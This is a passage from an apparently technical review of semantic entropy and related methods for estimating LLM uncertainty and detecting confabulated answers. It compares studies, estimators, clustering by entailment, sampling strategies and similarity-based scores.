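| Average number of meanings, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Semantic entropy performed best on both datasets, but its lead over the next-best measure was small, at 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA before rounding. Under stricter grading rules, the lead on TriviaQA stayed at 0.020 or more, but the lead on CoQA fell to 0.009, and to 0.002 when an answer had to match the reference exactly. Kuhn and colleagues consider exact matching too strict for CoQA because its answers are so varied.

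P(True) did far worse than the entropy measures, but that comparison is less informative because Kuhn and colleagues had the computing power for only a 30-billion-parameter model and ten worked examples in the prompt. The original work on P(True) used a 52-billion-parameter model and twenty examples.

The score is based on the idea that a model that doesn't know the answer tends to produce several different ones. The most direct evidence for this comes from counts of distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained about twice as many meanings when the graded answer was wrong as when it was right.

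Even so, the count alone predicted errors less well than normalised sequence entropy, which ignores meaning. On CoQA, the count scored 0.66, well below the entropy's 0.75. A likely reason is that the count gives the same score to every question whose ten samples all share one meaning. Since every question has at least one meaning, the average of 1.27 for right answers implies that all ten samples agreed for at least 73% of them. By the same reasoning, they agreed for at least 23% of the wrong ones. Semantic entropy, as Kuhn and colleagues computed it, can still separate these questions by the samples' token probabilities, so much of its advantage over the count on CoQA probably comes from those probabilities. Some of the unanimous "wrong" answers may also have been right, since the automatic grades agreed with a human's on only 89% of the 200 CoQA answers that Kuhn and colleagues checked.

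A count from ten samples also misses meanings that the model would produce only occasionally. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for these unseen meanings. Two of the corrected counts ranked above all but one of the other methods that don't need access to the model's internals. The count therefore performed poorly in 2023 partly because it underestimated the number of meanings.

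### Model size, samples and temperature

The advantage of semantic entropy grew with model size. On CoQA, it was clear only for the larger OPT models. At the smallest size, both answer accuracy and the AUROC of semantic entropy dropped.

Semantic entropy's advantage also grew with the number of samples. Further samples tend to repeat earlier meanings, often in new words, and Kuhn and colleagues attribute the widening gap to semantic entropy's better handling of these duplicates. But in tests with up to twenty samples on CoQA, with the three smaller models, using more than ten brought no significant improvement.

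The best temperature was 0.5 on both CoQA and TriviaQA. At high temperatures on CoQA, however, normalised sequence entropy did better than semantic entropy. To find out why, Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the same-meaning judgements at a temperature of 1.5 by hand. Only 61% were correct, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures. Many of the sampled answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, which could not be sorted well by meaning. The token probabilities of those strings still carried some information about accuracy.

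Too little variation among the sampled answers also makes semantic entropy less effective. Sampling with a method that concentrates on the most probable strings produced answers that overlapped much more, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735. A meaning-level score therefore needs samples varied enough to reveal disagreement but coherent enough for a classifier to interpret.

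### The 2024 test on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues, including all three of the 2023 paper's authors, repeated the comparison in *Nature* with models tuned to follow instructions: Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). They asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters.

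The researchers took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (queries typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Six models and five datasets give 30 combinations.

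For every question, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and graded another answer sampled at 0.1, close to greedy decoding. GPT-4 did the grading, and GPT-3.5 judged which samples shared a meaning. Karin Verspoor, who wrote a commentary for the same journal, objected that using one language model to evaluate a method based on another "does seem circular", according to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* Farquhar and colleagues had checked both steps against human judgements and reported good agreement for the judgements of meaning.

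The study compared semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy is the length-normalised sequence entropy of the earlier study. P(True) again showed the model its sampled answers, now with up to twenty worked examples. Embedding regression is a supervised probe, a logistic regression trained on graded questions that uses the final hidden state (the last set of numbers the network computes before the softmax) to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

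| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it needs no graded examples. However, the probe had only 400 training questions per dataset, which is few for a classifier that takes in thousands of hidden values, and it might have done better with more.

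One question in the study asks which sector of construction includes refineries, power plants and mills. Llama 2 answered the industrial sector every time, but in very different wording. Naive entropy marked the answer as doubtful, while semantic entropy correctly did not. Semantic entropy did worse on a question about the launch date of BSkyB's digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the clustering treated these as different meanings. As a result, semantic entropy flagged a correct answer that naive entropy would have passed. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on why the person is asking.

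### Why the lead grew

The lead over normalised sequence entropy was 0.099 in 2024, compared with 0.014 to 0.026 the year before. Part of this increase is to be expected if the argument is right, because a full sentence can be worded in many more ways than the short phrases typical of TriviaQA, which leaves more variation for the grouping to remove.

Other changes make the two figures hard to compare. In a blog post about the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues say they switched to a different estimator of semantic entropy, which gave "much better results", and fixed token-handling bugs that had made the 2023 figures much worse than they should have been. Some of the larger lead may therefore come from better estimation rather than grouping.

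The sampling temperature may also have favoured semantic entropy. The 2024 study sampled at a temperature of 1, which weakens sequence entropy as a baseline, according to the 2023 measurements. The study excluded the least likely tokens, which limits this effect. Farquhar and colleagues report that their own method was not particularly sensitive to how they sampled. If naive entropy was more sensitive, a lower temperature would have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

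The trend with model size did not continue. Average AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all model families and sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) did seem to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive for very capable models. They give no standard errors for the averages because they consider consistency across datasets a better guide to how far the result generalises.

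### Semantic entropy without token probabilities

The study also introduced discrete semantic entropy, which replaces the probability of each meaning with its share of the $M$ samples:

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{M_c}{M}$$

Here $M_c$ is the number of samples in class $c$. If ten samples fall into three meanings in groups of seven, two and one, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If the groups are eight, one and one, it is 0.64 nats. The number of meanings is three in both cases.

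The discrete version performed about as well as the standard one, so a developer can use it with a model that returns only text, as Farquhar and colleagues did for claims in biographies written by GPT-4. The result also suggests that token probabilities add little once samples have been grouped. They seem to have added a good deal on CoQA in 2023, probably because all ten samples had the same meaning for so many questions. Such agreement was less likely in 2024 because the questions were harder without their passages and the temperature was higher.

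### Errors that change from sample to sample

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D.

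The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, reason badly in a systematic way, or give false answers because training rewarded them. In all these cases the samples can agree with one another and still be wrong. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. He added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

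Arbitrary answers are wrong often enough for semantic entropy to predict errors in general, as the experiments tested by counting every wrong answer in the AUROC figures, whatever its cause. This finding is more substantive than the score's ability to pick out arbitrary answers, which is hardly surprising because high semantic entropy means almost the same thing as "arbitrary". Because the figures include errors of every kind, Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

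They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, since embedding regression can learn to spot errors of any kind but did worse than a score suited to only one kind. This inference is weaker than the main result. Embedding regression may have done badly simply because it had little training data. Also, nobody sorted the wrong answers into arbitrary and consistent ones, which would have required little more than checking how often each wrong answer recurred among the samples.

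### Questions the two studies left open

The two studies give good evidence that entropy over meanings predicts errors better than entropy over strings when several sampled answers are available and the questions have short factual or numerical answers. Neither study included the sequence probability of a single answer among its baselines, so neither shows that sampling and grouping answers works better than the token-probability score that takes the least compute.

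An apparent benefit of grouping answers by meaning can come from sampling several answers instead. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that a model with half a billion parameters answered incorrectly with "D", at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper concludes that the model was confident about its tokens but not about its answer. But each answer is a single letter, so there are no paraphrases to merge, and entropy over strings would also be 1.92 bits. The two measurements are also very unlikely to describe the same distribution, because a model that gives "D" a probability of nearly 1 would produce it in almost every sample, unless the sampling used a different prompt or much more random settings.

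Both studies measured how well the scores ranked answers, but neither tested calibration, i.e. whether a meaning with a probability of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, which have had no post-training, are well calibrated over meanings on open-ended questions, even though they are trained only to predict the next token. The proposed explanation is roughly that if a simple adjustment to the probabilities of meanings would make them more accurate, it would also lower the training loss, so a well-trained base model should have few such adjustments left to make. The finding supports the idea that the distribution over meanings contains information about correctness. It applies most directly to base models like OPT, and less directly to the instruction-tuned models in the 2024 study, which were trained further with other objectives.

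The gain in accuracy also has to justify the extra computation. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that generating and comparing the extra samples brings the total to about ten times the computation needed to simply answer the question, and suggest that about five samples are usually enough. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, treats this extra computation as a major limitation. It trains a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, so no extra answers are needed after training. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, these probes detected errors better than probes trained to predict accuracy directly, but not as well as the methods that generate several answers.

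## How grouping answers by meaning sets the uncertainty

To compute semantic entropy, a program groups the sampled answers by meaning, then estimates the probability of each meaning from a few samples. Mistakes in either step change the score even when the model's answers stay the same.

### Sorting answers with an inference model

Kuhn and colleagues sort the answers with an inference model, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Theirs, DeBERTa-large, labels each pair of texts as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction or neutral. The clustering algorithm, known as bidirectional entailment, takes the sampled answers one at a time:

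1. The first answer starts a cluster.
2. The program takes the next answer and the first member of an existing cluster, and puts the question in front of each.
3. The inference model judges whether the cluster's answer entails the new one, and then whether the new one entails the cluster's answer.
4. If the label is "entailment" both times, the new answer joins the cluster. If not, the program repeats the comparison with the next cluster.
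5. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one.

Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born, and the samples are "Warsaw", "In Warsaw", "Poland" and "She was born in Warsaw". "Warsaw" starts the first cluster, and "In Warsaw" joins it. "Poland" follows from "Warsaw", but "Warsaw" doesn't follow from "Poland", so "Poland" starts a second cluster. "She was born in Warsaw" matches "Warsaw" in both directions and joins the first cluster. If the test checked only whether each new answer follows from "Warsaw", it would put all four answers in one cluster.

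Comparing each new answer with one member of each cluster saves work. The example takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to check every pair. Ten samples take nine comparisons if they all share a meaning and 45 if they all differ. According to Kuhn and colleagues, each comparison is faster than generating one token from the main model, so sorting adds little to the time sampling takes.

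When checked against hand labels for 300 generations from each dataset, the inference model's judgements were correct for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (the paper's appendix gives 95.3%). These rates apply to single judgements, and each question needs several. If errors were independent, nine judgements with 92.7% accuracy would all be correct only about half the time. The real figure is probably higher because many samples are identical or nearly so, and therefore easy to match. Still, when ten samples agree, one wrong judgement that splits off a single answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats.

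### When the judgements conflict

Comparing an answer with only one member of a cluster works only if two answers that match a third also match each other. An inference model's judgements may not be transitive in this way. For example, if three answers date an event to "the early 1990s", "around 1993" and "the mid-1990s", the model might match "around 1993" with each of the others but not match those two with each other.

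The result then depends on the order of the samples. If "around 1993" comes first, both others join it, and the entropy is 0. If either of the others comes first, the program makes two clusters, and the entropy, with the samples weighted equally, is 0.64 nats. Four of the six possible orders give 0.64 and two give 0, so part of the score is due to chance.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it caused no noticeable problem in practice. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, counted the conflicts for two models on TriviaQA. On average, the algorithm grouped 0.006 to 0.012 pairs per question that failed the two-way test and separated 0.024 to 0.028 pairs that passed it. Together, these make three or four conflicting pairs per hundred questions.

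Their own algorithm judges every pair before merging any answers. It reduced wrongly joined pairs to between 0.002 and 0.004 per question, but did not reduce wrongly separated ones. The order of the samples therefore seldom matters for very short answers. The counts include only judgements that conflict with one another, so they would not reveal a mistake that the inference model makes consistently.

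### How finely to divide meanings

Even an inference model with no conflicts has to draw the line between a difference in meaning and a difference in wording. The position of that line sets the score. In this example the ten sampled answers are the same in every row, and only the grouping changes:

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest clusters merged | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
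| Original | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Largest cluster split | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1.28 |

Splitting a cluster with probability $p$ into two parts, with shares $q$ and $1-q$, raises the entropy by

$$\Delta H=p\,\bigl[-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

Splitting the cluster of six into four and two therefore adds 0.6 × 0.637, or 0.38 nats. A finer grouping can never lower the entropy, and the increase is largest when the cluster being split is large and the parts are equal.

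A finer grouping can change how questions rank by uncertainty because it raises some scores more than others. The increase depends on how many of a question's answers are near the line between same and different meaning. Suppose a second question has samples that split eight to two between contradictory answers, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. The question with clusters of 6, 3 and 1 has an entropy of 0.90, so it ranks as more uncertain. If its two largest clusters differ only in detail and the program merges them, its entropy falls to 0.33 and it ranks as less uncertain.

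Answers that differ only in precision are especially hard to group. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues give the example of a model asked whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The sampled answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth", but not the other way round, because there has been more than one Queen Elizabeth. The two-way test therefore puts them in separate groups, even though most people would take both to mean the same queen.

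In the example, George VI has 62.5% of the sampled probability and each of the other three answers has 12.5%. The entropy is 1.07 nats with the two Elizabeths apart and 0.90 with them together. (The paper prints 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, which is the entropy of the five strings before any grouping.)

If entailment in one direction were enough to group two answers, the two Elizabeths would merge, but so would "Warsaw" and "Poland". A vague answer such as "a British monarch" would match all the names in the coronation example, even though the names contradict one another. The mismatch that Farquhar and colleagues reported between "1998" and "1 October 1998" also comes from a difference in precision, and no fixed rule about precision will suit every question.

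### The estimator printed in 2023

Once the answers are in clusters, the program still has to estimate the entropy from the clusters it has seen. Kuhn and colleagues print this formula, where $|C|$ is the number of distinct clusters among the samples:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\ln p(C_i\mid x)$$

They call it an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy, meaning that its average over all possible sets of samples would equal the true value. This is wrong. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.20 nats, while the true entropy is 0.33 nats.

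The formula is wrong because it gives every distinct cluster equal weight, so the rare meaning matters as much as the common one. Entropy weights each meaning's $-\ln p$ by its probability. Averaging over all ten samples, nine in the common cluster and one in the rare one, gives the correct value of (9 × 0.105 + 2.303)/10 ≈ 0.33.

Ten samples miss the rare meaning about 35% of the time, and the formula then gives only 0.105 nats. The formula's average over all possible sets of ten samples is 0.82 nats, well above 0.33.

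| Cluster probabilities | True entropy | 2023 formula, both clusters seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

The formula can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. If both clusters appear among the samples, it gives a model that puts 99% of its probability on one meaning a much higher uncertainty than a model that is evenly split. When the cluster probabilities sum to 1, the result is at least $\ln|C|$, so the formula behaves partly like a count of meanings, and that count alone predicts errors fairly well.

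Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, note that Kuhn and colleagues used this improper estimator in their experiments, and report that a proper one predicts errors better. Their explanation is that researchers can sample strings but can't sample meanings directly. Strictly speaking, every sampled string is also a sample of its meaning, but researchers don't know the probability of that meaning and have to estimate it from the same few samples.

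### The 2024 estimator and its discrete version

Farquhar and colleagues replaced the formula. Their estimator adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster, rescales the totals to sum to 1 and applies the ordinary entropy formula:

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)}{\sum_{\mathbf{s}}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(x)=-\sum_{c}\hat p(c\mid x)\ln\hat p(c\mid x)$$

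Both sums over $\mathbf{s}$ cover only the sampled strings. In the example with clusters at 0.9 and 0.1, this gives the correct 0.33 nats if the samples include every string in both clusters.

Each distinct string should count once, however often it appears among the samples. Otherwise its probability affects the result twice, through the number of times the model produced it and through its weight. In the example, if one cluster contains a single string sampled nine times and the other a single string sampled once, counting the repeats raises the estimated share of the common meaning from 0.9 to 0.988 and lowers the entropy to 0.07 nats.

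Rescaling also discards information. If all the sampled answers to a question share one meaning, the score is zero, whatever their probabilities. The 2023 version could give such questions different scores.

For random samples, Aichberger and colleagues recommend the discrete version, which weights each cluster by its share of the samples. These shares are correct on average, but the method tends to underestimate the entropy, mainly because a small number of samples can miss rare meanings. If two meanings have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, ten samples give an average estimate of 0.27 nats, below the true entropy of 0.33. This happens because entropy is concave, so its average over varying shares is lower than its value at the average share.

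The discrete score also can't exceed $\ln M$, because $M$ samples can form at most $M$ clusters, each with a share of $1/M$. The maximum is 2.30 nats for ten samples and 1.61 for five. A question with 50 equally likely meanings has an entropy of 3.91 nats, and one with 500 has 6.21, but ten samples from either would be nearly all different and score close to 2.30. This limit matters less for detecting errors than for measuring entropy, since a model that spreads its answers over 50 meanings is unlikely to be right on a question with one correct answer.

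*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* measured how far discrete semantic entropy falls below the true entropy on five instruction-tuned models. The true entropy is unknown, so the paper uses the 2024 estimator with 100 samples as a reference. Discrete semantic entropy was below it on average at the usual sample sizes. The paper also calculates that ten samples will probably miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four, if the probabilities of meanings follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies often do.

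### Allowing for meanings that did not appear

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a habitat from a limited number of sightings. A useful clue is how many species appear exactly once. If there are many, the sample has probably missed others. The same paper applies this idea to meanings, using a method known as Good–Turing estimation. If $k$ meanings appear among $n$ samples and $f_1$ of them appear only once, the estimated coverage and total number of meanings are

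$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n},\qquad \widehat{|S|}=\frac{k}{\hat C}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

The paper calls the total number of meanings the semantic alphabet size. Clusters of 6, 3 and 1 give an estimate of 3.3 meanings. Clusters of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an estimate of 10, even though only six have appeared. Coverage is the share of probability that belongs to the meanings already seen. The estimate treats it as the share of all meanings that have been seen, which assumes that meanings are about equally likely. The estimate is therefore too low if the missing meanings are rarer than the observed ones.

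The formula also fails when all ten samples differ, because the denominator is zero. In this case, the paper's hybrid estimator uses a "continuous" count from Lin and colleagues, which is calculated from the inference model's entailment probabilities for every pair of answers. That count equals the number of clusters when every pair matches completely or not at all, and it can otherwise fall between whole numbers. In all other cases, the hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates.

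To correct the entropy as well, the paper adapts a formula that Chao and Shen developed for ecology. It multiplies each cluster's share by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen meanings. It then divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear at least once in $n$ samples:

$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

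Rare meanings therefore count for more, to make up for other rare meanings that the sample missed. With Good–Turing coverage, the entropy of the 6, 3, 1 grouping rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats, and that of the more scattered grouping rises from 1.61 to 2.18 nats.

With the hybrid estimate of coverage, this formula was closest to the reference in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions (BioASQ), its mean squared error was 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for the uncorrected discrete score. The corrected entropy also detected wrong answers better than the other black-box estimators of semantic entropy, but not as well as the paper's best corrected counts of meanings. A more accurate estimate of entropy is therefore not necessarily the best predictor of errors.

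### Using the probability of unseen answers

The species method infers unseen meanings from counts, but a developer with access to token probabilities can measure how much probability the samples leave out. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues show why this matters with two versions of their coronation example. The five sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in the first version, and the second halves each answer's probability, for a total of 0.4. The 2024 estimator rescales both to the same distribution and gives 1.07 nats each time, although the model could still give many other answers in the second version.

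Evidential semantic entropy doesn't scale the probabilities. It uses evidence theory, an extension of probability that can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. The possibilities are George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anything else. The weight of "queen elizabeth" goes to the set containing the two Queen Elizabeth possibilities. This captures the one-way entailment, so the program doesn't have to either merge the two answers or separate them. The unseen probability goes to the set of all five possibilities.

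To get a single score, the method divides each set's weight equally among its members and computes the entropy of the result. The score is 1.27 nats when the samples cover 0.8 of the probability and 1.52 nats when they cover 0.4. Unlike the 2024 estimator, the method gives a score above zero when all the samples share a meaning but leave some probability uncovered.

Dividing the unseen probability equally is somewhat arbitrary, because the samples provide no evidence that the unseen answers are split this way. In the second case, each of the five possibilities gets a fifth of that probability, so "anything else" gets no more than Edward VIII does.

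Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on ten models and four datasets, with five samples per question and a prompt that asked for the briefest possible answer. The method had a higher AUROC than each of seven other scores in significantly more than half of the 40 model-dataset combinations. The gains over semantic entropy were small. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.817 for the 7-billion-parameter base Llama 2 and from 0.782 to 0.795 for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon Instruct.

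Much of the benefit may come from the unseen probability. Used alone as a score, without grouping answers by meaning, it averaged 0.797 on the same Llama model, almost as high as semantic entropy. It averaged only 0.750 on Falcon Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, so it is a less dependable replacement for grouping there.

The method doesn't suit long answers. Any long string has a tiny probability, so the unseen share is close to 1 for almost every question and doesn't separate certain answers from uncertain ones. Length normalisation can't fix this because the normalised figures don't sum to 1 over all possible strings.

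### Choosing the answers by beam search

Sampling answers differently can reduce the number of missed meanings. When a model strongly prefers a few short answers, random sampling keeps returning them. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% to 50% of ten random samples were repeats when answers were two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when they were eight tokens or longer.

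They replace random sampling with beam search. At each step the program extends each of its $M$ partial answers by one token and keeps the $M$ most probable results. It ends with $M$ different strings, which it weights by their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1.

In one of their examples, the question is what caused the death of the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Ten random samples from a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, included "cancer" four times and "breast cancer" three times. None of them was "tuberculosis", although the model gave it a probability of 0.154. Beam search found ten strings, including "tuberculosis", with a total probability of 0.64. Even with better sampling, the program still has to decide how finely to group the answers, such as whether "cancer" and "breast cancer" mean the same thing.

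Fadeeva and colleagues derive a condition for when beam search is the better choice. They study a score they call dissimilarity, the average difference in meaning between the answer shown to the user and the model's other possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of this average, with an expected squared error of at most $1/(4M)$. Beam search has no random error, but it ignores every string outside the beam. If the strings in the beam have a total probability of $m_B$, its squared error is at most $(1-m_B)^2$. Beam search is therefore sure to do better when

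$$m_B>1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

For ten strings, the threshold is 0.842. Gemma met it on 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, including 40.9% of those with two-token answers but only 2.2% of those with six-token answers. The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes the largest possible difference between the strings inside and outside the beam. In the tests, beam search also helped in many cases that did not meet the condition. Averaged over six models and six datasets, the PRR of dissimilarity rose from 0.421 with random samples to 0.449 with beam search. On both datasets used to measure the effect of length, the advantage was negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more.

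For semantic entropy, the reported gain is larger but harder to interpret. On Gemma's base version, the average rose from 0.401 with random samples to 0.472 with beam search. (The table calls the measure PR-AUC, but its averages match the PRR figures elsewhere in the paper.) But the random-sample version used the faulty 2023 formula, while the beam version weighted each cluster by its probability, so the comparison changes both the sampling and the estimator. Another score for the whole question, the average difference between all pairs of answers, uses the same kind of average in both versions and barely changed, from 0.469 to 0.467. So some of the apparent gain for semantic entropy may come from correcting the formula.

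In the 2023 study, semantic entropy performed worse when the answers came from a randomised form of beam search, because they overlapped heavily. Fadeeva and colleagues also use beam search, but they keep all the different strings from a single search and weight them by probability. The two results are compatible, and they show that the most probable strings are useful only if they differ in meaning. In a long answer, the ten most probable strings may all be rewordings of one meaning.

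Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for answers with different meanings. Their method starts from one answer and uses the inference model to find the tokens that matter most to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the claim, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little. The method picks a replacement that would change the meaning and to which the language model assigns a reasonably high probability, then has the model complete the sentence from that point.

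Answers found this way would make the model look too uncertain if each counted equally, because the search favours answers that disagree. A standard correction, importance sampling, weights each answer by $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability under the model and $q$ its probability under the search. If the search is five times as likely as the model to produce an answer, that answer counts for one fifth. Aichberger and colleagues report better error detection than earlier methods on question answering, with less computation. The correction works only if the search has a reasonable chance of finding every likely meaning, because weighting cannot account for a meaning that never appears.

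### Degrees of similarity instead of clusters

Even with better sampling and estimators, clustering treats any two answers as either the same or different in meaning. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that this loses gradations. For example, when "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures fall in separate clusters, "extremely high" counts as no closer to "somewhat high" than to "moderate".

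Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the clusters with a table of similarities between every pair of answers. Walha and colleagues use the same kind of entropy with similarities computed from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. If $K$ is the table, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself, the score is

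$$H_{\mathrm{VN}}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/M$. They sum to 1, so the formula can treat them like the probabilities of separate meanings. For two answers with similarity $s$, they are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Identical meanings give an entropy of 0 and unrelated ones give 0.69 nats. If "Queen Elizabeth" and "Queen Elizabeth II" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33, between the values for merging the answers and separating them. When every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the matches form clean clusters, the score equals discrete semantic entropy.

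Conflicting judgements can still make the score impossible to calculate. If "around 1993" fully matches both "the early 1990s" and "the mid-1990s" but those two have a similarity of 0, one of the three eigenvalues is −0.14, whose logarithm is undefined here. Kernel language entropy avoids this by converting the similarities into a kernel, a table whose eigenvalues are never negative. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, object that this conversion makes the score hard to interpret and may lose information. They also object that the computation grows with the cube of the number of answers, though for ten answers it is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate them.

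Their alternative uses the similarities $f$ directly, in a score inspired by estimates of entropy from the distance between neighbouring data points:

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(\frac{f(\mathbf{s}^{(i)},\mathbf{s}^{(j)})}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum adds up an answer's similarity to every answer, including itself. An answer similar to many others has a large sum and lowers the score, while an isolated answer raises it. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the most similar answers dominate the sum. Similarity can be measured by overlap in wording, with the inference model or with sentence embeddings. A second version weights each answer by its probability.

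Nguyen and colleagues prove that suitable choices of $f$ turn their scores into discrete and standard semantic entropy. For the discrete version, each pair in the same cluster adds $1/M$ to the inner sum and every other pair adds nothing. An answer in a cluster of six out of ten then has a sum of 0.6. The average of six values of $-\ln 0.6$, three of $-\ln 0.3$ and one of $-\ln 0.1$ is 0.90 nats, as before. The proof shows that the new scores can express everything semantic entropy can, but not that a particular similarity measure will predict errors better.

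The difference is clearest when every sample forms its own cluster. With ten samples, discrete semantic entropy is then always 2.30 nats, whether the answers are close paraphrases with different details or have nothing in common. With $\tau=1$, the nearest-neighbour score is −3.21 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9 and −2.54 if every pair has a similarity of 0.1. The score is negative here because it isn't a true entropy, but a higher value still means more uncertainty. The score would help when ten answers all name Paris but each adds a different fact.

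Nguyen and colleagues argue that such cases are becoming more common because newer models write longer answers. On five question-answering datasets, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On SQuAD, the number of clusters rose with answer length (rank correlation 0.83). Their score's AUROC there was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and the lead tended to be larger on questions with more clusters. The score's AUROC was 0.78 with five samples and 0.79 with ten or twenty.

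Other researchers' tests give less support to graded similarity. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* ranked the nearest-neighbour score sixth of ten methods. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that kernel language entropy had almost the same average AUROC as semantic entropy, at 0.804 against 0.802 on the base Llama 2 model and 0.787 against 0.782 on Falcon Instruct. They asked for the shortest possible answers, however, which leaves few partial matches for a graded score to use. Nguyen and colleagues themselves found that one version of kernel language entropy did worse than discrete semantic entropy.

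Graded similarity also requires deciding which differences matter. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ by one letter, and a score based on wording or embeddings may rate them as nearly identical, although sotorasib targets only G12C. A good inference model would treat them as contradictory. A strict test may therefore be safer for short factual answers, where one character can make an answer wrong, while graded similarity is better suited to sentences that agree on the main point and differ in detail.

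## Methods that combine token probabilities with meaning

Token probabilities are misleading when an answer can be worded in many ways, and agreement among samples can't be used to rank questions by confidence when every sample agrees. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two kinds of information complement each other and that a score should use both.

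Combining token probabilities with meaning doesn't guarantee a better score. Standard semantic entropy combines them, but in Vashurin and colleagues' question-answering tests, its average prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over three models was 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the answer's sequence probability alone. This may be partly because semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, while sequence probability measures confidence in the particular answer being graded.

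### CoCoA: probability multiplied by disagreement

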